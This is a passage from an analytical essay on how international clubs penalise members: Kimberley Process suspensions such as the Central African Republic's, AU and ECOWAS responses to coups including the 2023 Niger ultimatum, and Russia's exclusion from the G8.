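The Kimberley Process, an international scheme meant to keep "conflict diamonds" out of legal trade, has a harsher penalty than the EU's freeze on Hungary's funds, which still let Hungarian companies sell to the whole single market. If a country loses its place in the scheme, no other participant may buy its rough (uncut and unpolished) diamonds. The scheme took effect in 2003, after campaign groups such as Global Witness had documented how rebels in Angola and Sierra Leone paid for their wars with diamonds. According to Beevor's *A blunt tool for a delicate task* (2024), diamond companies supported it because they feared a consumer boycott. It now has 60 participants representing 86 countries, since the EU takes part as a single bloc (IANS's *Kimberley Process Meeting in India to focus on sustainable natural diamond trade* (2026)).

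### How the scheme works

Participants in the Kimberley Process, which is not a treaty, undertake to pass national laws that meet the minimum standards in *Annex I Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* (2008). A government office in the exporting country issues a certificate for each parcel of rough diamonds, and the parcel travels in a tamper-resistant container. The importing country must require the certificate, confirm that the parcel has arrived and keep the original certificate accessible for at least three years. Participants must also refuse to trade rough diamonds with any country outside the scheme.

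Participants supervise one another. They publish figures on production and trade, which can expose a country that exports more than it mines, and they discuss each other's controls at a yearly meeting called the plenary. They can send a review mission to a country if there are credible signs of serious non-compliance, but only with its consent.

Kimberley Process participants decide by consensus, and if they cannot agree, the chair holds consultations. The founding rules contain no suspension clause and, unlike Article 7 of the EU treaty, do not exclude an accused country from the decision.

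Refusing to trade with outsiders also required permission from the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members may not normally reject goods from one country that they accept from another. WTO members granted a waiver in 2003. The trade magazine JCK reported that the waiver would cover Kimberley participants and any other WTO member that asked to be included. The waiver is temporary, and Global Affairs Canada's *Statements of Canada* (2024) lists a request to extend it on the WTO's agenda that December. A club that wants to punish members by cutting off trade in another good would need a similar waiver or an exception in trade law.

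A producer that is removed immediately loses its legal export market, because the other participants' laws already forbid trade with outsiders and customs officers only have to enforce them. Selling at home is a poor substitute because most rough diamonds have to be cut and polished abroad. ANI's *India Strengthens Global Trade While Hosting Kimberley Process Event* (2026) quotes India's commerce secretary as saying that the country cuts and polishes more than 90 per cent of the world's diamonds. The loss from a penalty, L, is therefore large for a country that depends on legal diamond exports.

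The chance of a penalty depends partly on how the scheme defines a conflict diamond. The term covers rough diamonds that rebels or their allies use to finance a war against a legitimate government. The rules define neither "rebel movement" nor "legitimate government". Diamonds that finance a government's violence are not covered.

### Five cases

| Country | Trigger | Decision | Duration | Condition for return | Result |
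|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republic of the Congo | Could not prove where its diamonds came from | Removal from the scheme | 2004–2007 | Credible controls on origin | Readmitted |
| Venezuela | Stopped issuing certificates reliably from 2005 | Its own withdrawal | 2008–2016 | Ability to meet the scheme's rules | Much of its output went through Guyana |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Rebels held the diamond areas | UN Security Council embargo | 2005–2014 | Peace and progress towards Kimberley controls | Legal exports resumed after the civil war |
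| Zimbabwe (Marange fields) | Killings and forced labour by the army | Work plan with supervised exports | 2009–2011 | Agreed reforms | Exports cleared while the army kept control |
| Central African Republic | Rebels seized power | Suspension | 2013–2024, partly eased from 2016 | State control of mining areas, with traceable exports | Legal exports collapsed and smuggling grew |

Participants removed the Republic of the Congo for failing to show where its diamonds came from (doc.surf's *Kimberley Process Certification Scheme*). Paperwork failures are easier to establish than human rights abuses, and few countries had a reason to protect a small exporter. Yet Venezuela also failed to meet the paperwork requirements, and the other participants never suspended it. Beevor says this was because its smuggled diamonds did not finance rebels.

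Zimbabwe's army took over the Marange diamond fields in late 2008. Human Rights Watch counted at least 107 deaths, documented forced labour by adults and children, and called for Zimbabwe's suspension from the Kimberley Process. But it conceded that human rights were only "implicit" in the scheme's rules. Instead of being suspended, Zimbabwe accepted a work plan in 2009, and Marange stones could be exported only under supervision. Two years later the participants cleared the exports, although the military still controlled the fields. Global Witness said the new deal also stripped local observers of their official status, and the group left the scheme, which it had helped to found.

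The definition produces odd results when rebels take power. In 2003 François Bozizé captured Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic (CAR), with forces that had exploited diamonds on the way. Once he became president, he no longer led a rebel movement, so his diamonds no longer counted as conflict diamonds. The participants suspended the country for two months and readmitted it after he promised to keep conflict diamonds out of its exports.

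A coalition of armed groups called Séléka overthrew Bozizé in March 2013, and the participants imposed a temporary suspension that May. International shipments continued anyway. In June 2014 the participants imposed a full suspension, citing the shipments as a threat to the scheme's credibility. By then Séléka had lost power, and a transitional government had inherited the penalty.

### Smuggling under the suspension

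| Year | Legal exports from the CAR (carats) | Share of 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 365,917 | 100% |
| 2016 | 10,653 | 3% |
| 2018 | 11,526 | 3% |
| 2022 | 118,044 | 32% |

Mining continued throughout. LandLinks, a website on land and resource rights, cites a US Geological Survey estimate that the country produced 330,000 carats in 2017, almost as much as it had legally exported in 2012. Other estimates vary widely. *Illicit diamond flows CAR* (Verbruggen, 2022) reports a 2019 field survey that suggested only 187,000 carats a year. Even on that figure, exports at the 2018 level would have been about 6 per cent of production. Before the suspension, by contrast, smugglers took from less than 10 per cent to 20 per cent of the country's diamonds, according to estimates by experts whom Beevor interviewed.

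Most smugglers crossed into Cameroon. In 2016 the scheme's chair, Ahmed Bin Sulayem, acknowledged that conflict diamonds were entering Cameroon and said monitors had been investigating for months (National Jeweler's *Conflict Diamonds Are Crossing into Cameroon, Report Says*). From there the stones could reach a trading centre such as Dubai, where their origin was easy to hide. A Kimberley certificate covers only one transaction, so a dealer who resells a stone does not have to pass on the original certificate. Dealers may also combine stones from several countries into a "mixed origin" parcel, with almost no oversight. The scheme does not cover cut and polished stones.

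Investigators did trace one case, involving Badica, a Central African diamond-buying company. Belgian authorities seized diamonds in Antwerp whose certificates gave the Democratic Republic of the Congo as their origin. Investigators believed that Badica's associates had bought them in areas under Séléka's control and moved them through Congo and Dubai. The UN imposed sanctions on the company in 2015 and lifted them in 2021, after it promised better checks on its suppliers. These sanctions targeted a single buyer, whereas the Kimberley suspension applied to the whole country.

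Legal traders seem to have lost more from the suspension than armed groups did. The International Peace Information Service (IPIS), a Belgian research institute, reports in *Kimberley Process lifts conflict diamonds embargo on the Central African Republic* that miners received lower prices and many turned to gold, which was not embargoed. Armed groups then earned more from gold. A former UN investigator told Beevor that the groups' total revenue had probably not fallen. The suspension was only one cause of the shift to gold, since violence had also driven many Muslim diamond buyers into Cameroon and gold prices rose sharply in 2020.

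Unlike Hungary's government, which could have met the EU's conditions but chose not to, the transitional government in Bangui could not meet the Kimberley Process's conditions because it didn't control the mines in the east. The government lost export taxes, while the rebels, who were not members of the scheme, kept selling diamonds through smugglers. The people responsible for the breach therefore had little incentive to comply, however large the government's loss.

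### Whether approved zones worked

The participants tried to spare areas that the government controlled. In July 2015 they agreed in principle to allow exports from "green zones", and the following year they cleared exports from Berbérati, in the south-west (National Jeweler's *Kimberley Process OKs Exports from One Area of CAR*). A zone had to be under government control, free of rebel interference, safe to move through, and effectively monitored. By 2019 eight districts had qualified.

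At first the zones hardly worked. According to LandLinks, the five zones then approved produced about 164,000 carats in 2017. In 2018 the whole country legally exported about 7 per cent of that amount. If output stayed the same, nearly half of the smuggled diamonds came from zones where miners could have sold them legally.

The checks were part of the problem. Monitors had to inspect each parcel before export, and parcels sometimes waited in Bangui for one to three months. The companies that bought diamonds worked on thin margins and could not afford to tie up their money for so long. They also paid for food and equipment while miners dug, often for weeks without a find. Smugglers bore none of those costs, so they could offer miners a better price. Smugglers also ran little risk. The study on LandLinks found that none had suffered consequences in recent years.

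In 2019 the scheme let exporters ship first and send photographs of the parcels to the monitors, who compared each parcel's mix of sizes, colours and clarity with what the zone normally produced. Legal exports recovered to 118,044 carats in 2022, worth almost $14 million according to the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime.

It is hard to say how much of the recovery was genuine. One former monitor told Beevor that the photographs were often poor and arrived months late, after buyers had dispersed the stones, and that smugglers might be imitating the expected mix. Some of the increase could therefore be eastern diamonds passing as south-western ones. Although strict checks had pushed legal stones into the illegal market, loosening them made it easier for banned stones to enter legal trade.

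### The lifting in 2024

Consensus also made it hard to end the suspension. Beevor reports that the need for consensus helped to block a proposal for more zones, because any participant could keep the existing restrictions in place by objecting. IPIS says that Russia first put fully lifting the suspension on the agenda when it was chair in 2020 and 2021, and that pressure increased in 2024, when the United Arab Emirates was chair. A review mission, postponed since 2019 because of insecurity, visited in September 2024. In November the Kimberley Process (2024) announced that it had readmitted the country.

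The participants attached no condition except that the government report on its progress in 2025. Armed groups still dominated the north-east and profited from diamonds there. In the same week, the UN Security Council extended its peacekeeping mission because of the threat these groups posed. IPIS is not neutral, since it belongs to the coalition of campaign groups that observes the scheme. But the Council's decision supports IPIS's view that politics mattered more than conditions at the mines.

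According to JCK's *Kimberley Process Lifts Embargo on Central African Republic*, the scheme no longer designates any diamonds as conflict diamonds. Lifting the embargo has not ended smuggling. *Captured Riches* (Behalal, De Koning and Dukhan, 2025) describes a 177-carat stone, one of the largest ever found in the country, that disappeared in January 2025 without any record of a legal export.

### Russia and the G7 bans

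Russia mines more diamonds by volume than any other country. After it invaded Ukraine in 2022, campaigners and Western governments argued that its diamonds were helping to pay for the war. But the scheme's definition of conflict diamonds covers only those that fund rebel movements, not governments. Changing the definition or suspending Russia anyway required consensus among the participants, including Russia, so Russia could block either step.

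The G7 countries therefore acted outside the scheme. They banned direct imports of Russian diamonds from January 2024 and in March began extending the ban to Russian stones cut in other countries. The extension was much harder to enforce because Russia could legally export rough diamonds to India with Kimberley certificates, and the stones no longer needed certificates once polished.

The EU planned to make proof of origin compulsory for rough and polished diamonds from September 2024, then postponed this to March 2025 and exempted goods that predated the rules (Freedman 2024, *EU Adds Key Exemptions to Russian Diamond Sanctions*). JewelleryNet (2025) reports that the deadline for polished stones was delayed again, to January 2026. The EU also tightened a rule that smugglers of Central African diamonds had exploited, by requiring the certificate for any mixed parcel of rough diamonds entering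 the EU to name every country where the stones were mined.

A ban by some buyers costs the seller less than exclusion from the whole scheme, but it does not need the seller's consent. Suppose Russia sells diamonds worth 100, of which 60 would normally end up with G7 customers. If the ban forces Russia to sell those elsewhere at a discount of one fifth, it loses 12. Exclusion from the Kimberley Process might cost it 80, but its expected loss is zero as long as it can block the decision. The real discount is unknown, and it will be small if traders can easily disguise the stones' origin.

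### The dispute over the definition

Participants have tried repeatedly to widen the definition of conflict diamonds. A three-year review ended without agreement in New Delhi in 2019. In May 2025, the African Diamond Producers Association proposed new wording that the industry's World Diamond Council said had broad support, but that November's plenary in Dubai deadlocked over violence by states. Australia, Canada, Switzerland, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the EU wanted the definition to cover violence by state armed forces, according to IDEX Online's *Sunk* (2025). Many African producers replied that this would politicise the scheme and undermine state sovereignty.

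Each side can point to the other's self-interest. Western governments wanted a rule that would cover Russia, while a producer whose army or police guard its mines could lose its exports under a wider definition of conflict diamonds. The African association's members mine about 60 per cent of the world's rough diamonds, so participants could hardly adopt a definition over their objections, even if the voting rules allowed it.

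The Dubai plenary could not agree on a chair for 2026 either (JCK's *Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With “Everybody Frustrated”*, 2025). India later took the post and hosted the next plenary in New Delhi from 30 November 2026. When that meeting began, the definition of conflict diamonds still covered only those that finance rebels. At the opening, Ronnie VanderLinden, the World Diamond Council's president, asked for "a decision on two words" instead of another review (IDEX Online's *WDC Chief*).

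### Does consensus keep the scheme together?

Critics regard the failure over state violence as a reason to stop supporting the scheme. In 2017 IMPACT followed Global Witness out of it. IMPACT is the successor to Partnership Africa Canada, another of the groups behind the original campaign. Its *False Consumer Confidence in Diamonds* (2017) says many civil society groups want the definition of conflict diamonds to cover smuggling, tax evasion and human rights abuses as well as violence by governments. In their view, a certificate misleads buyers if it calls a stone conflict-free when soldiers have beaten the people who dug it up.

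Defenders of consensus argue that it keeps as many countries as possible in the scheme and following common rules. This matters for enforcement because exclusion hurts only if few buyers remain outside. If Russia had left or been expelled, India would have had to stop importing Russian stones or break the scheme's rule against trading with non-members. If India had kept buying them, any country suspended later would have had two large trading partners, Russia and India, willing to ignore the penalty.

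They can also cite a reported fall in conflict diamonds from 4 to 1 per cent of legal sales. Beevor notes that industry sources are among those who credit the scheme for this. But the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone ended in 2002, before the scheme took effect, so much of the fall would probably have happened without it.

The defenders' argument is stronger for changes to the rules than for suspensions. A large producer may well leave if the others can rewrite its obligations against its will. If its own records are in order, it has less reason to leave over a rule that lets them suspend a country whose exports plainly exceed its production. The participants could let an independent panel decide such cases on the trade figures, with no veto for the accused country. Such a panel would have caught the Republic of the Congo and perhaps Venezuela, but not Russia, whose diamonds had valid certificates.

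## Suspending governments after coups: the African Union and ECOWAS

Coups are much easier to recognise than conflict diamonds, whose definition participants in the Kimberley Process have argued over for years. The soldiers who carry out a coup usually announce it on television. The African Union (AU), which has 55 member states, suspends most governments that take power in a coup, often within days. The West African bloc ECOWAS also suspends them, and has closed borders, frozen members' money and threatened to invade. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left ECOWAS in January 2025 but stayed in the AU, although it had also suspended them.

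### A breach that is easy to see

The AU's predecessor, the Organization of African Unity (OAU), adopted the anti-coup rule at a summit in Lomé, Togo, in July 2000. The Lomé Declaration (OAU, 2000) lists four unconstitutional changes of government. Three replace an elected government by force: a military coup, an intervention by mercenaries, and a takeover by armed dissidents or rebels. The fourth is an incumbent's refusal to hand over power after losing a fair election.

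The declaration gave the perpetrators up to six months to restore constitutional order. During that time their government could not attend the organisation's policy meetings, though the country remained a member and still owed its contributions. If they still refused after six months, the other members could add visa bans, limits on official contacts and trade restrictions, while taking care that ordinary citizens did not suffer disproportionately.

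The same summit adopted the AU's founding treaty. Article 30 bars governments that come to power "through unconstitutional means" from the AU's activities (African Union, 2000). The AU's *African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance*, adopted in 2007, added a fifth trigger, constitutional changes that infringe the principles of democratic change of government. The charter also forbids coup leaders to stand in the elections meant to restore democracy.

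The AU's Peace and Security Council, which has 15 member states, applies these rules. The charter requires the Council to suspend a state when it finds that an unconstitutional change of government has occurred and diplomacy has failed. If members do not reach consensus, two thirds of them can decide, and a member takes no part in decisions on its own case. A junta therefore needs more than one ally on the Council to block suspension, whereas Hungary needed only Poland in the EU. In February 2026, Egypt's foreign minister chaired the meeting that considered Sudan's suspension. Egypt and Algeria both wanted to end the suspension, but the Council declined to lift it, according to Pan-African News Wire's *African Peace and Security Council Declines to Lift Sudan's AU Suspension* (2026).

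In the inequality, p is close to one for an open military coup, but L is small because a suspended government loses little more than its seat at AU meetings.

The fifth trigger requires more judgement. Other governments make that judgement, and some of their leaders have rewritten their own constitutions. Guinea's president Alpha Condé changed the constitution in 2020 and won a third term, but the AU suspended Guinea only in September 2021, after soldiers had overthrown him. *Presidential Term Limits and the African Union* treats such constitutional changes as undemocratic and argues that the AU should do more to monitor them. For now, the rule works much better against coups than against presidents who change the constitution to stay in power.

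### Coups in seven countries compared

Gabon and Madagascar do not belong to ECOWAS; the other five countries did at the time of their coups.

| Country | Coup | AU suspension | Further ECOWAS measures | Election promised | What happened | AU status, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mali | August 2020, May 2021 | June 2021, after a brief one in 2020 | Borders closed, assets frozen, January–July 2022 | February 2022, then February 2024 | No election | Suspended |
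| Guinea | September 2021 | September 2021 | Travel bans and asset freezes for junta members | By the end of 2024 | Coup leader won in December 2025 | Readmitted January 2026 |
| Burkina Faso | January and September 2022 | January 2022 | No border closure | By July 2024 | No election | Suspended |
| Niger | July 2023 | August 2023 | Borders closed, assets frozen, force threatened | Within three years | No election | Suspended |
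| Gabon | August 2023 | August 2023 | Not a member | August 2025 | Coup leader won in April 2025 | Readmitted April 2025 |
| Madagascar | October 2025 | October 2025 | Not a member | October 2027 | Pending | Suspended |
| Guinea-Bissau | November 2025 | November 2025 | Targeted sanctions threatened | December 2026 | Postponed to November 2028 | Suspended |

None of the seven held an election within the six months that the Lomé Declaration allowed. The AU has readmitted only Guinea and Gabon, each after its coup leader won the presidency.

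Guinea's coup leader, Mamady Doumbouya, won 86.7 per cent of the vote. AFP's *African Union says lifting sanctions against Guinea* (2026) reports that he had banned protests and that the authorities had arrested some opponents and driven others into exile. The Peace and Security Council congratulated him and, according to Guinee360's *Union africaine : la Guinée sort de l'isolement après quatre ans de suspension* (2026), lifted Guinea's suspension under Article 26 of the charter, which applies once the situation that led to the suspension "is resolved". Article 25 bans coup leaders from standing for election.

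Everyone knew who had led the coup, so the Council cannot have ignored the ban for lack of evidence. It may have ignored it because a general who cannot stand has little to gain from holding an election, and the ban therefore raises C, his cost of complying. But if a coup leader can return by winning a vote he controls, other officers may see suspension as a waiting period. Guinea's suspension lasted 52 months and Gabon's 20, compared with a median of about 13 months for the AU suspensions that had ended by 2014.

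Mali's rulers have not even held a controlled election. General Assimi Goïta first promised a handover to civilians in 2022. In July 2025 a legislature appointed by the military gave him a five-year mandate, renewable "as many times as necessary" without a vote, according to allAfrica's *Mali* (2025).

Colonel Michael Randrianirina took power in Madagascar after deadly youth-led protests over water and electricity shortages. He denies that this was a coup and says the constitutional court legally handed him the presidency. The AU suspended Madagascar the day after the takeover, despite the court's decision. Africanews' *Madagascar presidential election scheduled for October 2027* (2026) sets out the electoral commission's timetable.

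In March 2026 the Peace and Security Council urged Madagascar's leader, Randrianirina, to keep strictly to his promised 24-month transition, but his programme, quoted in allAfrica's *Madagascar* (2026), allows him to revise the dates. By October he was refusing political dialogue. Oeil d'Afrique's *Transition à Madagascar : Randrianirina refuse le dialogue* (2026) points out that no binding text holds the government to the 24 months.

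Soldiers in Guinea-Bissau seized power the day before election results were due. ECOWAS suspended the country the next day, and the AU followed a day later. ECOWAS rejected the junta's first timetable, according to Anews' *Guinea-Bissau sets presidential, legislative elections for Dec. 6* (2026), and kept open the option of targeted sanctions. On the first anniversary of the coup, the transitional president postponed the elections by almost two years, saying the technical and financial conditions were not in place (AP's *Guinea-Bissau's military junta postpones elections until 2028* (2026)). His prime minister had meanwhile announced that he was leading a new party, according to The Rio Times' *Guinea-Bissau Still Has No Election Date* (2026).

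### The exception for Chad

Critics who accuse the AU of double standards point mainly to Chad. In April 2021 the army announced that President Idriss Déby had died of wounds suffered while fighting rebels. A military council led by his son Mahamat took over, suspended the constitution and dissolved parliament, whose speaker should have become interim president. The Peace and Security Council sent a fact-finding mission but did not suspend Chad. It asked for elections within 18 months and wanted members of the military council not to stand. Mahamat Déby extended the transition by two years, stood in the May 2024 election and won.

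Article 30 applied to Chad because it covers any government that comes to power unconstitutionally. Defenders of the decision could point out that nobody had overthrown the elder Déby, that rebels were advancing on the capital, and that Chad's army was important to the regional fight against jihadists. These facts might take the case outside the Lomé Declaration's definition of a coup. The AU seems to have valued Chad's army more than consistency, much as other organisations have been less likely to suspend states with oil or strong allies.

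The decision also made later suspensions easier to criticize. Less than two months after Déby's death, the AU suspended Mali over its second coup, although Mali was fighting jihadists too. Juntas could reasonably conclude that the penalty depended both on how they had taken power and on how useful they were to other governments.

### The ultimatum to Niger

ECOWAS had some reason to think heavier pressure would work. In 2017 its troops entered the Gambia after President Yahya Jammeh refused to accept an election defeat, and he went into exile. In January 2022 it closed borders with Mali and froze its assets because the junta wanted to delay elections by up to five years. The junta then promised a vote by February 2024, and ECOWAS lifted these sanctions in July 2022, about a year and a half before the vote was due. Holding some of the frozen money until after the vote would have preserved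 some leverage.

On 26 July 2023 members of Niger's presidential guard detained the elected president, Mohamed Bazoum. Four days later ECOWAS leaders met in Abuja and gave them one week to reinstate him. ECOWAS's *Final Communique* (2023) of 30 July warns that the leaders might use force if the deadline passed. They also took immediate measures:

- They closed land and air borders with Niger and banned commercial flights.
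- They suspended all trade and financial transactions, as well as services including utilities.
- They froze the state's assets in the region's central banks and in commercial banks, and cut Niger off from two regional development banks.
- They imposed travel bans and asset freezes on the officers, their families and any civilians who joined the new government.

The junta kept Bazoum in detention. In ECOWAS's *Final Communique* (2023) of 10 August, the leaders noted that the week had expired and ordered the bloc's standby force to deploy, but it never went. Almost two years later, ECOWAS leaders were still complaining about how slowly the force was being prepared, according to Ukpong's *ECOWAS appoints Chief Negotiator to manage Sahel States' withdrawal*.

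Niger was also a much harder target than the Gambia, which is tiny and almost surrounded by Senegal. Mali and Burkina Faso said they would treat an attack on Niger as a declaration of war, and in September 2023 the three juntas signed a mutual defence pact, the Alliance of Sahel States (AES). The threat of force had united the juntas against ECOWAS but had not made Niger's officers back down.

On 28 January 2024 the three governments announced that they were leaving ECOWAS. They called its sanctions "inhumane and irresponsible" and accused it of failing to help with their security crises (Africanews' *ECOWAS sets exit date for coup-hit states* (2024)). Less than a month later ECOWAS lifted most of its sanctions on Niger, but the juntas still formed a confederation that July and left ECOWAS on 29 January 2025, after a year's notice.

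### What leaving cost

The three states lost their votes in ECOWAS and any guaranteed right to its benefits. In June 2025 ECOWAS leaders decided to move three agencies out of Burkina Faso and Mali. The water resources centre went to Guinea, which the AU had still not reinstated, and the animal health centre to Guinea-Bissau, which had a coup five months later.

Citizens of the three countries kept much of what they used most from ECOWAS membership. ECOWAS asked its remaining members to keep granting these citizens the privileges of membership, including free movement, according to AP's *3 coup-hit West African nations formally leave ECOWAS in an unprecedented disintegration* (2025). In July 2026, Journal du Mali's *CEDEAO* (2026) still described the arrangements for movement, trade and security as provisional.

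The three also stayed in the West African monetary union and kept its currency, the CFA franc. This left the juntas exposed to one of the penalties they had complained about, because the union's common central bank holds its members' reserves and ECOWAS had relied on it to freeze Niger's assets. The juntas apparently judged that replacing the currency would be worse than running this risk. Ejime (2026), in *ECOWAS, AES Commit to Cooperation and Mutual Respect Despite Split*, reports that Niger also turned to Nigeria for fuel in 2025, months after accusing it of destabilisation.

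They turned to Russia and to each other for security. This is a form of hedging, which means building or buying substitutes so that losing a supplier hurts less. Mali had already brought in fighters from Russia's Wagner group, and the three states have created a joint force. After Goïta visited his two allies in November 2026, sources close to the talks said that Russia remained their strategic partner in security and defence (allAfrica's *Ce que l'on sait des échanges du président de transition du Mali* (2026)).

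The substitutes have kept the juntas in power but have not made their countries safe. Mohammed (2026) reports in *Burkina Faso, Niger, Mali Resume Talks with ECOWAS After Withdrawal* that an al-Qaeda affiliate and a separatist group attacked several places in Mali on 25 April 2026 and killed the defence minister. Niger had left the Multinational Joint Task Force, which fights jihadists around Lake Chad, in March 2025. But the insurgencies are more than a decade old, so leaving ECOWAS cannot be the main cause of the violence.

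The option to leave limits how much pressure a club can apply. Suppose a junta is certain to lose 80 from sanctions if it refuses to hold an honest election, and would lose 60 by holding one. It holds the election. If it can escape the sanctions by leaving the club, and would lose 50 by leaving, it leaves. If the club lets former members keep benefits worth 20, the junta loses only 30 by leaving, and even a junta that would lose just 40 from an honest election will leave.

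ECOWAS's generosity to its former members has this drawback, but the alternative, ending free movement, would have hurt migrants and traders on both sides of the border far more than the generals.

The two blocs held their first ministerial talks in Dakar on 17 October 2026 and set up working groups to negotiate a cooperation agreement. allAfrica's *West Africa* found no sign in their communiqué that the three states would return to ECOWAS. Senegal, which chairs ECOWAS, then sent its foreign minister to Niamey and Bamako (The Rio Times' *Senegal Sends Envoy to Mali's Junta Leader* (2026)).

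### Why they stayed in the AU

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas describe the three withdrawals as an attempt to save face after suspension. That is probably part of the reason, but the AU had also suspended these governments, and they did not leave it.

The AU had done them much less harm, since it closed no borders and froze no assets. An African Union paper on sanctions had raised the possibility of a peace enforcement mission against juntas that made no progress, but the AU did not send one. ECOWAS asked the AU to endorse all its decisions on Niger. When the AU's Peace and Security Council announced Niger's suspension in August 2023, it only took note of ECOWAS's planned military deployment and asked for a study of the consequences.

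The AU also kept talking to the juntas, as its charter requires. The head of its Commission spent two days in Bamako in July 2026. *Mahmoud Ali Youssouf en mission à Bamako pour relancer le dialogue* (2026) notes that Mali's suspension covers only participation in AU bodies. A government loses little by staying on those terms, and it has no other continental organisation to join.

Economic sanctions alone do not explain the exit from ECOWAS. Mali did not leave in 2022, when ECOWAS sanctions against it were in force, and Burkina Faso left even though ECOWAS members had never closed their borders with it. By 2024, ECOWAS had since threatened to invade Niger, and the departing states had formed an alliance. Guinea, whose junta faced only personal sanctions, stayed.

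### Whether the rule deters coups

In data compiled by the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, Africa averaged about four coup attempts a year between 1960 and 2000, and about two a year over the next two decades. The timing of this decline fits the Lomé Declaration, but also the end of the Cold War, when the superpowers stopped backing rival officers, and the spread of elections in the 1990s.

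The coups since 2020 make it harder to believe that the suspension rule is a strong deterrent. The Guardian Nigeria's *AU suspends Guinea-Bissau after coup* counts ten in the five years to November 2025, when the rule was already well known. Officers who attempt a coup already risk prison or death, so missing AU meetings is unlikely to stop them. The rule may still deter some plotters if they expect foreign donors to follow the AU's lead.

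After the decision not to suspend Chad, coups took place in Mali in May 2021 (its second), Guinea in September and Sudan in October. Each had strong domestic causes, and Mali's first coup came before the decision, so the sequence is only weak evidence that leniency encouraged the later coups.

The rule seems mostly to delay full recognition for coup leaders who are willing to hold elections. It may also influence what they do during the delay. The prospect of readmission may have been one reason Doumbouya and Gabon's Brice Oligui Nguema held elections, which Goïta has avoided.

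### Harm to civilians and ECOWAS's defence

Five days after ECOWAS imposed its sanctions on Niger, human rights groups asked it to reconsider them because civilians were already the main victims of the coup (FIDH's *Niger* (2023)). Nigeria, which had supplied about 70 per cent of Niger's electricity, cut off the supply. In October the junta reduced the year's planned budget by 40 per cent. Western donors had suspended aid at the same time, so ECOWAS was not responsible for the whole shortfall. But its broadest measures were hard to reconcile with the Lomé Declaration's concern for ordinary citizens, and they let the junta blame foreigners for shortages.

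ECOWAS can defend its response on legal grounds, since its members had adopted a protocol on democracy in 2001 and Niger's president had won an election. In its communiqué of 10 August 2023, ECOWAS said the junta had "defiantly repelled" every diplomatic effort. By then soldiers had taken power in four of the bloc's 15 members within three years, and milder treatment of Guinea and Burkina Faso had not brought elections. Leaders who feared for their own positions had reason to make an example of Niger. These are good reasons for a severe response, but weaker ones for threatening an invasion without a force ready to carry it out.

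ECOWAS was more cautious with Guinea-Bissau. The bloc's leaders closed no borders and reserved sanctions for those responsible for disrupting the election. Their chair, Sierra Leone's president Julius Maada Bio, did say the region "cannot allow the illegal abortion of a democratic process", according to The Zambian Observer's *ECOWAS suspends Guinea-Bissau* (2025). Guinea-Bissau has stayed in ECOWAS, though its junta now plans to rule for three years instead of one.

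## Excluding a state from an informal group: Russia and the G8

ECOWAS could close borders and freeze assets because its members already shared institutions that controlled them. The G7, by contrast, has no charter, budget or secretariat. It became the G8 when Russia joined its summits in the 1990s. After Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, the other seven leaders stopped meeting as the G8, which required neither a breach clause nor Russia's consent. Russia has not been readmitted, but it still holds Crimea.

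### What Russia was given, and why

An informal group consists of little more than its meetings. One member chairs it each year, hosts the summit and sends the invitations, and the leaders negotiate a joint statement. An excluded state loses its place at the summit, its say in the statement, its turn as host and the status of membership. It keeps its trade, loans and treaty rights, because the group never provided them.

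Moscow's interest in the group began before the Soviet Union broke up. Kortunov (2019) describes how Mikhail Gorbachev presented his reform plans to the G7 leaders in 1991, in a long meeting outside their London summit. A coup attempt against him a month later set the idea of including Moscow back by several years. Western leaders, above all President Bill Clinton, then brought in Boris Yeltsin to support his democratic and market reforms and to make NATO's expansion easier for Russia to accept. They expected the reforms to continue but set no entry conditions comparable to the EU's.

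The date of Russia's admission is unclear. MPR News' *Putin's out of the club for now* (2014) counts 20 years of Russian participation, which implies 1994. Kommersant (2026) dates its membership from 1997, and UA.News' *Trump said that the war in Ukraine might not have happened* (2026) from 1998. Russia took part in more of the summit each time, and no treaty marked when it became a member. The G7 therefore granted the reward of membership gradually, before the reforms were finished and without getting a written promise that it could later accuse Russia of breaking.

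### The Hague Declaration

Russia was due to host the G8 summit in Sochi in June 2014. On 2 March, as Russian forces were taking control of Crimea, the other seven members suspended their preparations "for the time being", according to the text published by the G7 Research Group. In a second statement they warned of further action, individually and collectively, if Russia annexed the peninsula, which it did on 18 March.

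Six days later the seven leaders met in The Hague during a nuclear security summit. "We will suspend our participation in the G-8 until Russia changes course," they wrote in *The Hague Declaration* (2014), and until the group was again "able to have a meaningful discussion." They agreed to skip the Sochi summit, keep their foreign ministers away from an April meeting in Moscow, and hold their own summit in Brussels in June.

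In these words, the seven leaders suspended their *own* participation, without expelling Russia or mentioning its membership. The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Unfazed by Loss of G8 Membership* (2014) nevertheless calls the decision an expulsion, one sentence after describing Russia's membership as on hold. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, used this ambiguity, saying that in an informal club "no one issues membership cards" and no one can expel anyone (BNE's *No one can kick Russia out of G8*). His point was formally correct but did little to help Russia. Eunews quotes the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, as saying that for the moment there was no G8, "not as summit nor as format".

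Unlike in the Kimberley Process, Russia had no veto over its exclusion from the G8, because each of the other seven members was only deciding which meetings to attend. But this method works only if nearly everyone stays away. If two or three of the seven had gone to Sochi, Vladimir Putin could have hosted them and called it a G8 summit.

### Conditions for return

In the declaration, the seven demanded that Russia respect Ukraine's territorial integrity, open talks with its government and accept international mediation. They did not make any of these demands an explicit condition for resuming the G8, and "changes course" could mean meeting all of them or only some. The seven would also judge whether a discussion would be "meaningful".

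Individual ministers later suggested different conditions for Russia's return. In August 2016 Germany's foreign minister, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, mentioned progress on the wars in both Ukraine and Syria, according to TASS, the Russian state news agency. Five months later his Italian counterpart, Angelino Alfano, hoped for Russia's return but thought it premature without evidence that Russia was complying with the Minsk accord, RFE/RL reported. That accord dealt with the fighting in eastern Ukraine, not with Crimea. Conditionality depends on clear demands, and by 2017 Russia could reasonably have been unsure what it had to do to return.

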